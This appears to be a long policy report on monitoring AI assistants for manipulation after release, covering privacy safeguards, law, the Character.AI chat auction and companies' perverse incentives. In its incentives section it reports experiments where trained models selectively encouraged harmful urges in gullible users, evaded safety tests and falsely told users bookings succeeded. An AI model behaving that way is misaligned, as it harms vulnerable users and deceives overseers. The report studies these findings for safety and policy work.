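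Muscle signals are a more immediate privacy risk because researchers can already decode typed text from them with fairly few errors. Raw data from a wristband could therefore reveal passwords and private messages. A provider can avoid most of this risk by storing only the commands the band recognises.

### Labels without human readers

The simplest protection is to have a classifier label the conversations and show staff only the totals. Staff then don't read users' chats, but the company still holds the text. The labels can also be more sensitive than the conversations they describe, for example when they mark a user as suicidal or delusional.

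The provider also can't easily avoid having people read some conversations, because it needs to know how often its classifier is wrong. If the harm is rare, they may have to read tens of thousands of private conversations in which nothing went wrong. The provider could use volunteers' conversations or artificial ones instead, but the classifier may make different mistakes on them.

### How Clio hides individuals

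Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, is the tool behind several of the Claude studies described earlier. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it turns conversations into general patterns:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar answers.
3. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
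4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

The researchers count anything that could identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15 as private information. When they checked the results from 5,000 conversations, they found no groups with private information. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside institutions run their own studies through the tool. Two, Stanford and Oxford, each studied about 250,000 Claude conversations, and Anthropic staff reviewed every group in the results before sharing them.

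These protections don't mathematically guarantee privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio on synthetic medical chats and found that personal details could still leak through its privacy layers. The paper argues that such systems need formal guarantees.

The minimum group size also hides the rarest harms. With a minimum of 50 accounts and a sample of 250,000 conversations, each from a different account, a harm with a rate of 0.076% would appear in about 190 conversations. If those fell evenly into five kinds of manipulation, each group would have 38 conversations and the system would discard them all. A lower minimum would reveal them, but a summary of ten conversations can come close to describing one person. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour.

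A provider that already knows what to look for can count it with a label instead. For example, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests breaking the company's election rules made up only about 0.002% of conversations. The minimum therefore mainly makes it harder to discover new kinds of manipulation, and discovering them is one of the main reasons to monitor a product after release.

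Anthropic tells users that Clio gives its employees no access to raw conversations, but this applies to research on general patterns. Tamkin and colleagues explain that for safety investigations, the company turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results to accounts. Anthropic used this version of Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were producing spam.

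Someone investigating manipulation might need a similar exception. To discover that one bank's assistant had pressured 300 customers, the investigator would have to link the conversations to the bank, though not necessarily to the customers' names.

### Processing on the device

A phone or pair of glasses could run the classifier itself, send the provider a yes or no, and delete the recording. The provider would never receive the bystander's face or the customer's voice. But the provider couldn't check whether the answer was right, and a classifier small enough to run on glasses will probably make more mistakes than one in a data centre.

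On-device monitoring protects privacy less if the assistant runs in a data centre, because the recording has to go there anyway for the assistant to reply. The provider can delete the recording soon afterwards, but users have to trust that it does.

Some arrangements leave the data with the business that uses the model. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announces a system for detecting misuse that stores data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. For a bank's assistant, this would keep conversations out of Anthropic's own storage but leave them with the bank, whose instructions may have caused the manipulation.

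### Adding noise with differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about one person from the data a system releases. A number called ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and a smaller ε means more privacy. In the simplest method, randomised response, each device sometimes sends a wrong answer by design.

Suppose a classifier on each user's device records whether an AI assistant put pressure on the user that week. The device reports the recorded answer with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1) and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 1, it reports the recorded answer 73.1% of the time. A device that recorded pressure is then about 2.7 times as likely to report "yes" as one that didn't. If the provider thought a user had a 0.1% chance of being affected, a "yes" would raise that to only about 0.27%.

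The provider knows how often devices give the wrong answer, so it can correct the total:

true rate = (reported share of "yes" − 0.269) / (0.731 − 0.269)

If nobody is affected, the provider should expect about 268,941 false "yes" reports. If 0.076% of users are affected, or 760 people, it should expect about 351 more "yes" reports in total. But that total typically varies by about 443 through chance, so the provider can't reliably tell the increase from chance variation. After the correction, the standard error is about 0.096 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.076% rate the provider is trying to measure.

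More users reduce the error, but slowly:

| Users | Standard error, in percentage points | Where 95% of estimates would fall if the true rate were 0.076% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.096 | −0.11% to 0.26% |
| 10 million | 0.030 | 0.02% to 0.14% |
| 100 million | 0.010 | 0.06% to 0.09% |

Only a very large provider could measure this harm with randomised response, and even one with 100 million users would probably miss a 20% rise from one month to the next. The figures also depend on the assumption that the classifiers on the devices make no mistakes.

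Slow harms are even harder to monitor privately, because each report reveals a little more about the user. If devices randomise a new answer every week at ε = 1, someone whose true answer is always yes will send about 38 "yes" reports in a year, compared with 14 for someone whose true answer is always no, so the provider could easily tell them apart. To keep ε at 1 for the whole year, each device would have to add so much noise that a weekly estimate from a million users would have a standard error of about 5.2 percentage points.

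The device could instead monitor its user privately for a year and send a single randomised answer at the end, such as whether signs of dependence had increased. This would let a provider study harm that develops slowly without collecting anyone's linked conversations. However, the provider would have to choose the question a year in advance and couldn't use the answer to help a particular user.

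The provider can add much less noise if it collects the true answers and randomises only the total it publishes. At ε = 1, the noise typically changes the count by one or two people, but users have to trust the provider with their answers. Secure aggregation reduces the need for that trust by encrypting the reports so that the provider can read only their sum.

Differential privacy can also protect written summaries. *Urania* (2025) describes a system that provides a formal privacy guarantee by releasing only keywords shared by several conversations. As with Clio's groups, the system leaves out a word that appears in only one conversation, even if that conversation is disturbing.

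### The law in December 2026

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to special categories of data, including health data and biometric data used to identify someone. A company needs explicit consent or another specific exception to process them. A voice recording becomes special-category biometric data if the company uses it to identify the speaker. If a classifier infers from the recording that the speaker is depressed, the result is health data. The regulation doesn't list neural data separately, though some of it will count as health data.

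Bystanders have rights under the GDPR too. The regulation exempts purely personal activities, so it may not apply to someone filming dinner at home. But the exemption doesn't cover a company that processes a wearer's footage, and in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it didn't cover a home security camera that also filmed a public street.

The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it generally treats them as high-risk. These rules could also apply to a monitor designed to protect people. For example, to check whether a voice assistant pressures anxious employees, a monitor might have to detect anxiety in their voices. A monitor that analyzes only the assistant's voice would avoid this problem. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems use special categories of data, under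 strict conditions, to detect and correct bias, but has no equivalent provision for manipulation.

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. An ordinary recording isn't necessarily a voiceprint, so the law may not cover a provider that keeps audio to judge its tone. It would probably cover one that recognises a customer's voice to link her conversations. About a dozen states also require everybody in a private conversation to agree to its recording, which matters for glasses with microphones.

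At least four states protect neural data by name, but they define it differently:

| State | What the law covers | Does it cover a wristband that reads muscle signals? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Measurements of the brain, spinal cord or other nerves | Probably |
| Colorado | The same, if a company uses them to identify someone | Only if used for identification |
| Connecticut | Measurements of the brain or spinal cord | Probably not |
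| Montana | Measurements of the brain, spinal cord or other nerves, but not physical effects such as movement | Unclear |

California lets people limit how companies use this data, while the other three generally require consent first.

In November 2025, the member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It calls for strong protection of neural data and closer regulation of products that may influence behaviour or encourage addiction. It isn't binding, so its effect depends on how governments act on it.

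### The sale of Character.AI's conversations

Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 showed that a company that runs out of money may try to sell its users' stored conversations. People talked to its AI characters for weeks or months, and the company kept every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Researchers would need this kind of archive to study harm that develops slowly.

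Users had some reason to think their chats were private. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) describes a US Justice Department filing in which the chatbot calls itself "a safe, confidential space" and promises not to share anything without permission. The department called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous", but the policy also stated that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

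Character.AI planned to auction its platform along with the chats of more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. The chats came with IP addresses and the risk scores of users the company had flagged as possibly in danger, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL CHALLENGES PLAN TO AUCTION OFF CHARACTER.AI USERS’ PRIVATE CHATS* (2026).

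The first bid was $10 million, from Smirks and Pangs, a company that was one day old when Character.AI selected it. The proposed agreement didn't require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). It also depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without further consent from users (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). Oregon's attorney general secured a court-appointed monitor to review the sale (Nguyen, 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*). In late November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the terms.

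Courts had faced a similar problem the year before, when the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt. In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri considered whether bankruptcy law overrides state limits on transferring personal data. The court approved a sale to a non-profit led by one of the company's founders. The same question would arise if a maker of brain-reading headsets went bankrupt, and its customers, like 23andMe's, would be unable to change their data.

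On December 2, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The company says this isn't a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner will keep the service running and users will keep their characters and chat histories. The sale excludes the accounts and data of users under 18. The company didn't explain what would happen to chats that users who are now adults wrote as children, which the attorneys general had also wanted to protect. The sale still needed the court's approval, and a hearing was scheduled for December 7 and 8.

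Many users wanted to return to their chats, so Character.AI couldn't simply have deleted them all beforehand. It could have deleted the risk scores, but the new owner may need those scores to protect the same users.

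## What perverse incentives does each approach create?

Every method of catching manipulation produces a number or a record, and a company can improve either without making its product safer. It can train a model to pass the tests, keep a harmful version because users love it, use signs of vulnerability to sell things, or avoid finding problems by not looking for them. Some of these incentives have shown up in experiments with simulated users and in the history of GPT‑4o. Evidence for the rest comes mainly from other industries and from what practitioners say.

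### Training to the test

Developers often choose the manipulation tests they run on their own models, and can keep training until the results improve. Suppose a bank's assistant pressures customers in 10% of conversations, at the same rate in each of 20 equally common kinds of situation, and the tests cover five of them. If the developer trains the model until the rate in those five is 1%, and the other 15 don't change, the measured rate falls by 90% but the overall rate falls only from 10% to 7.75%. This can happen without any cheating, because fixing the failures that tests reveal is part of a developer's job.

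Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) saw something similar by accident in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models learned to encourage some users' drug use or violence. The researchers then added standard safety-training examples to prevent this. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour barely declined, yet the models did better on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A developer that looked only at those tests would have thought the fix had worked.

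Developers also choose which results to publish, so they can be tempted to hide bad ones, though they don't always do so. Google DeepMind first released results from its manipulation study with the launch documents for Gemini 3 Pro, the model it had tested. The later paper by Akbulut and colleagues also reported how often the model used manipulative tactics and gave detailed results by subject and country, including the unflattering figures for finance.

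Outside evaluators usually address this by writing scenarios that the developer never sees and replacing them regularly. This makes it harder to train a model just to pass the test, but secret scenarios can still miss a harm that affects only certain users. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious responses to the kinds of conversation used in training, which outsiders can do only if the developer gives them access.

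### The cost of withdrawing a popular model

A staged rollout protects people only if the company is willing to withdraw the product. Withdrawing it gets harder as people come to rely on it, and popular models also bring in money. ChatGPT's mobile app revenue rose 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT‑4o in May 2024, according to estimates cited in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026).

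On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT‑5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT‑4o for most users. Users protested within hours, and within days the company brought GPT‑4o back for paying users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the sudden removal "a mistake", according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the campaign. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT‑4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using the campaign's hashtag, so the figures describe protesters rather than users in general.

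OpenAI retired GPT‑4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, 190 days after first trying to. By then, only 0.1% of users chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). That figure probably understates its popularity, because most users were on the free plan and couldn't choose it. The company also said that feedback from people who wanted GPT‑4o back had directly shaped GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2, and that users could now adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. Responding this way may simply be good service, but it also lets the most attached users influence new models and gives the company a reason to reproduce whatever made them attached to GPT‑4o.

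In October 2026, 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reported that supporters were still campaigning for GPT-4o, asking OpenAI to publish its weights so that it would survive. Users have also protested about the retirement of GPT‑5.6 (Blake, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, 2026) and of ChatGPT voices (TechRadar, *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’*).

A model doesn't need to plan any of this. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its withdrawal. But people also protest when they lose a useful tool, so their anger over losing GPT‑4o doesn't show that it manipulated them. OpenAI also didn't present the August removal as an emergency safety measure, and it might not have reversed the decision if it had been acting on clear evidence of harm.

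OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update of April 2025 within days, before users had much time to get attached to it, whereas GPT‑4o had been the default model for 451 days when GPT‑5 replaced it. The cases differ in other ways, but they suggest a dilemma. To detect a slow harm, a provider has to keep a release stage running for months, and by then some users may be too attached to the product to give it up without protest.

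Better notice might help, since Lai found that complaints about losing the choice of model were closely tied to the protest. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice of the final retirement, which didn't satisfy everyone. A company could instead tell early users at the start that a feature is on trial and when the trial ends. It could also write down in advance what result would make it withdraw the feature, and let someone outside the product team apply that rule. I think this is the best remedy, because the company would set the criteria before anyone knows how popular the feature will be.

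### Learning which users to manipulate

A provider has to recognise vulnerable users to protect them, and the same information could help it exploit them. Williams and colleagues showed that a model can learn to identify and exploit such users without being instructed to.

The researchers began with Llama‑3‑8B‑Instruct, which had ordinary safety training. Another model played the users and rated its responses. The researchers then trained Llama on the best- and worst-rated conversations, and repeated the process several times. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge. Most users were described as independent and approved of honest advice, but the rest were described as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and approved when it encouraged the urge.

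Even when only 2% of users were in the gullible group, the model learned to encourage them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Suppose independent users approve of honest advice 80% of the time and of encouragement 20% of the time, while gullible users approve of honest advice 20% of the time and of encouragement 90%. If the model can tell the groups apart, it gets the most approval by encouraging only the gullible users, however few they are.

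| The model's policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 78.8% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 21.4% |
| Encouragement for gullible users, honest advice for the rest | 80.2% |

Manipulating everyone fails badly, while manipulating only gullible people raises approval by just 1.4 percentage points. Even that small gain is enough for training to favour selective manipulation, because training reinforces whatever scores highest.

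On public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gullible users scored no worse than the original. Most test prompts don't suggest that the user is gullible, so they wouldn't trigger the behaviour. Similar targeting occurred when the descriptions didn't explicitly call these users gullible.

These experiments are two years old and used small models, simulated users and conversations of one or two turns. The researchers didn't try the method on real people because it would have been expensive and possibly unethical. The results show what this kind of training can produce, but they don't show how often that happens in products.

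Later evidence supports the general danger more than the targeting of particular users. OpenAI's April 2025 update, trained partly on thumbs-up ratings, flattered users in general. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful behaviour, such as misrepresenting a product, increased in nine out of ten comparisons, even though the models were told to be truthful.

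Some of these increases sound larger than they are. In the biggest, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, one model's rate went from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. The other model's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. El and Zou also showed product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). That model's rate of misrepresentation had risen only from 2.28% to 2.60%, so most of its advantage probably came from better writing.

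Some evidence also counts against the worry. Anthropic's preference model, which also rewarded honesty and harmlessness, didn't favour disempowering responses overall. The danger therefore depends on what a company rewards. It may grow as assistants adapt to individuals. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues, without having observed this in a product, that a personalised model could gradually shift what users want towards what is profitable while appearing only to serve their wishes.

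### Conversations as advertising data

Two of the largest providers already use conversations with their AI assistants to inform advertising, and a third uses personal data that people share with its AI services. The table draws on announcements and help pages from Meta (2025) and OpenAI (*Ads in ChatGPT*), and on Sood's (2026) account of Google's policy, *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos*.

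| Company | What can influence ads | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Text and voice chats with Meta AI, since December 16, 2025 | No ads based on topics such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation |
| OpenAI | The current chat, plus past chats and memory if personalisation is on | Free and Go plans only; no ads for under-18s or near topics such as health and politics |
| Google | Information from Gmail, Drive and Photos that users share through its Personal Intelligence feature | Users must connect the apps and can disconnect them |

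Meta's policy extends to conversations with Meta AI on sensing devices (smart glasses and Quest headsets), according to UploadVR's *Meta AI Data Will Be Used For Targeted Advertising From December*. In its announcement, Meta doesn't say whether it uses a speaker's tone as well as the words, and it doesn't mention muscle signals. Facebook's revised policy also includes the feedback people give the AI, as Naidu explains in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (2025), so a user's approval can serve more than one purpose.

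OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the system uses a language model to work out what a person intends over several turns. OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers never see the chats, and that it doesn't optimise for time spent. But in September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which people can talk to after clicking an ad. Whatever ChatGPT does, a business that sponsors an agent has an interest in what the agent persuades people to buy.

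*Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind job listing suggests Google is planning ads based on conversations with Gemini, though this isn't yet a product.

None of this shows that a company uses safety labels, such as a flag for emotional dependence, to choose ads. But a system has to recognise a conversation about depression to keep ads away from it, and a company could use the same classifier to find people who are easy to sell to. The limits also leave gaps. OpenAI's list of sensitive topics doesn't include money worries, and some financial companies can advertise.

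A company can also change its promises after people have come to depend on its product. The privacy group EPIC complained that Meta launched its generative AI features in September 2023 but didn't disclose the advertising plan until October 2025. By then, more than a billion people used Meta AI every month. Even data collected for safety can end up for sale, although privacy law may restrict its reuse. Character.AI originally planned to auction its users' risk scores along with their chats.

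Separating safety data from product teams would reduce the temptation. The safety team could keep the labels on individual users to itself and tell the product team only what it needs to fix the assistant, such as that the assistant pressures people who mention a divorce. Outside auditors could check the records of who had opened the data. But separation wouldn't have stopped the model that Williams and colleagues trained, which learned whom to target from ordinary conversations and ratings, without safety labels. The company would also have to limit its use of approval as a training reward.

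### When wellbeing becomes the target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. Rao and colleagues report that experts at the NIST workshops named it as a major challenge for monitoring. The experts also mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to look where data is easiest to find.

Facebook ran into this problem after January 2018, when it changed its news feed to favour "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as good for people's wellbeing and expected them to spend less time on the site. Facebook gave posts points for reactions, comments and reshares. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, from leaked documents, that a substantial comment could count for 30 times as much as a like. But people also write long comments when they are furious. Facebook's own researchers warned that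 the system was rewarding outrage, and some European political parties told the company they had shifted towards negative posts.

Facebook wanted to improve wellbeing, but the documents suggest that it also wanted to reverse a decline in comments and other activity. It measured engagement and treated that as a sign of wellbeing. An AI company that used a proper loneliness scale would avoid that mistake, but its score could still improve for the wrong reason. Suppose 100 of an assistant's 1,000 users are severely lonely, and the company rewards its product team for reducing that share. If the assistant becomes curt with lonely people and 60 of them leave, the share falls from 10% to 4.3% (40 of 940), although nobody is less lonely.

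Training a model against a measure can have a similar effect. In another setting used by Williams and colleagues, the assistant's booking tool failed, and the model learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of booking, which was harder to spot. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

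A company should therefore keep some measures out of training and staff bonuses and use them only to check the result. It should also survey people who have left and let someone outside the product team choose the questions. Even then, managers may be tempted to rely on whichever figure looks best. In March 2026, OpenAI gave "no impact on consumer trust metrics" as one reason for expanding its ads (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). It didn't explain how it measured trust, and users who didn't notice an assistant manipulating them would go on trusting it.

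### Reasons not to look for harm

Judging companies by how many incidents they report can penalize the one that monitors its products most carefully. Suppose two companies have the same number of users. The first causes 1,000 harms, finds 60% of them and reports 600. The second causes 2,000, finds 10% and reports 200. The first would look three times as dangerous even though it caused half as many harms.

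Participants in the NIST workshops said that companies lack incentives to report incidents, and that some have reasons to withhold information that would help society but hurt them. Rao and colleagues also cite competitive pressure, fear of lawsuits, and customers who may not want to pay for monitoring. Paperwork is another obstacle, and one participant described waiting months for approval of studies that were supposed to be exempt from full ethical review. These are practitioners' opinions, and the report doesn't measure how often such pressures prevent monitoring.

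Looking for harm can also create evidence for a lawsuit. Adam Raine's parents could allege that OpenAI failed to act on its own self-harm flags only because the company had built a system to raise them. The reporting deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice start when a developer learns that its model was involved in an incident, so a developer that never investigates may never have to report. Ignorance isn't a complete defence, because a court can ask what a company should have known. Some companies publish unflattering figures anyway, as OpenAI did with its estimates of users in distress.

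Legal protection could make companies more willing to investigate. Since 2005, US law has let hospitals send analyses of medical errors to specialised safety organisations, and patients' lawyers generally can't use those analyses in court. The law doesn't protect the original medical records. An AI law could likewise protect a company's analysis of what went wrong but not the chat logs or the flags made at the time. If it protected those too, companies could hide evidence from people they had harmed.

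Staff who report manipulation need protection too. California's SB 53 protects some AI developers' employees when they report catastrophic risks, but it probably wouldn't cover an employee who reports concerns that an assistant makes lonely people dependent.

Outside auditors help only if they don't depend on the company's goodwill. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. Manipulation is harder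 to measure than pollution, but an AI company that picks its own auditor creates much the same conflict of interest.

Regulators could also require companies to publish their monitoring effort alongside their incident counts, including how many conversations they checked and what share of harms they expect to catch. In the example, dividing 600 by 60% and 200 by 10% recovers the true totals of 1,000 and 2,000. But if the second company claimed to catch 50% of harms, its estimate would fall to 400. To check such claims, an auditor could plant artificial conversations containing known manipulation among the real ones and count how many the company finds. The planted cases would have to include subtle manipulation and, for a voice product, harmless words spoken in a manipulative tone, because companies would otherwise learn to find only the kinds that were planted.

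## Should monitoring replace tests or supplement them?

Monitoring should supplement tests, and hardly anyone argues that it should replace them. Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, want institutions to watch how people's use of AI changes over time, but even they write that this doesn't replace safeguards before release. People disagree more about how much a company should know before it lets the public use a new channel. Some would release it carefully and learn from use, others want substantial evidence from both before and after release, and a few would keep certain products off the market until someone has shown that they are safe.

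### Learning from use

OpenAI is the best-known advocate of learning from use, which it calls iterative deployment. The company once expected very capable AI to arrive in a sudden jump, and it initially withheld its early model GPT‑2 for fear of misuse. *How we think about safety and alignment* says OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

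The best argument for this is OpenAI's experience. After two years of letting developers build on its models, it reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. Tests based only on those fears would have missed these other forms. The same could happen with a new channel, since nobody yet knows how people will use an assistant that sees what they see.

OpenAI says it assesses models both before and after release. In July 2026 it called tests before deployment "essential" but accepted that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

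The argument is also weaker for new channels than for new models. Lessons from one text model probably apply to the next, because people use both in similar ways, but those lessons may not apply to a headset that reads brain signals.

The main objection is that learning from use turns users into test subjects. Public Citizen's *Counterfeit Companionship* accuses large technology companies of pushing "experimental, unsafe AI companions" onto the American public. Gizmodo's *California Could Get a 4-Year Ban on Toys With AI Chatbots* quotes Steve Padilla, a California state senator, as saying children shouldn't be "lab rats for Big Tech".

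Defenders can reply that some people have to use a product first, because no test without people can show what it does to them. OpenAI also says it may limit risky systems to trusted users or constrained settings. That exposes fewer people, but it prevents slow harm only if the group stays small until the harm appears. It also leaves open whether those people have consented, since a child with a talking toy, unlike a volunteer in a trial, doesn't know the product is being tested. The defenders' argument therefore supports trials with informed adults better than it supports an ordinary launch.

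### Combining the two

Rao and colleagues' NIST report recommends monitoring alongside tests, but acknowledges that validated methods for monitoring are still at an early stage. Stein and colleagues call pre-release information "insufficient" rather than useless. Two of them had already studied pre-release oversight in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which examined what AI regulators could learn from the FDA. About six months later, Stein and Dunlop argued for monitoring but wrote that it was "not a silver bullet".

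The strongest argument for using monitoring to supplement tests is that the two methods fail for different reasons. Tests miss problems nobody foresaw, while monitoring finds harm late and misses anything the provider doesn't record.

Critics can object that a company using both may end up with two weak checks instead of one good one. Suppose tests and monitoring each catch 60% of the ways a product manipulates people. If their failures are unrelated, only 16% get past both (0.4 × 0.4). If they miss the same 40%, the second check adds nothing.

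OpenAI compares its layers of protection to those in aerospace and nuclear power, where every layer has to fail before an accident happens. Layering works only if the layers have different weaknesses. If a test suite and a classifier both used only transcripts, both would miss a pressuring tone when the words were harmless.

Teams may also use each check as an excuse to neglect the other. Testers may let a doubtful result through because they expect monitoring to catch any problem, while the monitoring team may dismiss a warning because the model passed its tests. OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT‑4o despite expert testers' doubts because the results of other tests and a user trial were good, though neither measured flattery.

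A company can reduce this risk by choosing a second check because it differs from the first, and by deciding in advance which results from either would stop a release. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives. They suggest that the voluntary agreements under which government institutes test models before release could also cover usage data. An institute could then compare its test results with what happened after release.

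Some monitoring doesn't require reading anyone's conversations. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 publicly available tools that let AI agents read data or take actions. One of them, an unofficial connection to Google Calendar, appeared in December 2024. Anthropic built a similar feature into its product in April 2025, and OpenAI followed in August. The study doesn't address manipulation, but a regulator could track new tools that connect assistants to cameras or headsets in the same way. It might then have several months to prepare tests before most people had access to such connections.

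### Holding a product back

Padilla's office said California should "put the brakes on AI toys until they are proven safe for kids." His bill, SB 867, would impose a four-year ban on making and selling toys with AI chatbots for children under 16, to give the state time to write safety rules. The legislature passed it in 2026, according to *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, a press release from his office.

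Padilla has cited a talking teddy bear that shops temporarily stopped selling in 2025 after it discussed sex, knives and drugs, the Miami Herald reported. Such a ban would hold back a voice product, but the complaint about the bear concerns what it said, which people discovered without a new kind of test.

Advocates of neurorights, who want legal protection for the brain and mind, have mostly asked for consent and control over data, not a halt to sales. The nearest thing to a halt came in 2023, when Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, which makes a consumer EEG headset, to delete a former senator's brain data. The court also told the health and customs authorities to assess whether the headset complied with the law.

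The best argument for holding a product back until it has been tested is that this gives companies a reason to produce evidence. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group that studies the tech industry, cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's point that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to study them. The institute dismisses "FDA for AI" as a crude slogan but considers the history instructive. A company has little reason to pay for a year-long trial of how a brain headset influences wearers if it can sell the headset without one.

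But delaying approval also harms people. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a newsletter article, notes that the FDA approved the heart drug propranolol three years after it became available in Europe, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. The article cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs cost thousands of lives a year. It adds that AI models often last only 10 to 15 months, so a slow approval process could finish after the model was obsolete.

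Brain implants are the hardest case for anyone who wants to hold back neural devices. They can turn attempted speech into words for paralysed people who can't otherwise talk, and a general ban on reading brain signals would deprive them of this. But these patients get the implants through clinical trials, which in the United States need FDA approval before they begin. A pause on consumer headsets could exempt medical devices so that these trials continue.

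Regulators could also hold back a particular use instead of a whole device. For example, wearers would lose very little if regulators let a company sell a headset that measures concentration, but barred it from passing the readings to an assistant that recommends purchases until it had tested the combination.

Any pause needs a condition for ending it. "Proven safe" has no agreed meaning for manipulation, and no trial can rule out every harm that takes years to appear. A rule that required a trial and specified its size, length and passing result would be more useful than one that only made companies wait.

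### Turning an incident into a test

Tests and monitoring can improve each other. Suppose a customer reports that her bank's voice assistant spoke to her urgently late at night and got her to move her savings. A tester can rerun the saved conversation to see whether the assistant does it again. One harmless rerun is only weak evidence that the assistant is safe, because a model's responses vary. If the assistant repeats the behaviour one time in ten, the tester needs 29 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

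The tester can then change one thing at a time, such as the hour, the customer's tone or what the assistant remembers about her, to find what triggers the behaviour. The tester can write new scenarios around those triggers and keep some of them out of the training data.

OpenAI did something similar after its staff found unwanted behaviour in a model built for long tasks. It says that improving the model's results on tests based on those incidents also made the model safer in use, but it gives no figures.

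OpenAI's work on emotional reliance began with ordinary users. In October 2025, it published an estimate that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment, and added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the new test around cases where existing models had responded badly. The August version of GPT‑5 scored 0.507 on it, and the October version scored 0.976.

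The share of failures on the test therefore fell by 95%, from 49.3% to 2.4%, while OpenAI estimated a fall of about 80% in real use. The smaller improvement isn't surprising, because real use includes problems that the test's designers didn't select. A company that reported only the test score would have overstated the improvement in real use.

### Predicting behaviour from past conversations

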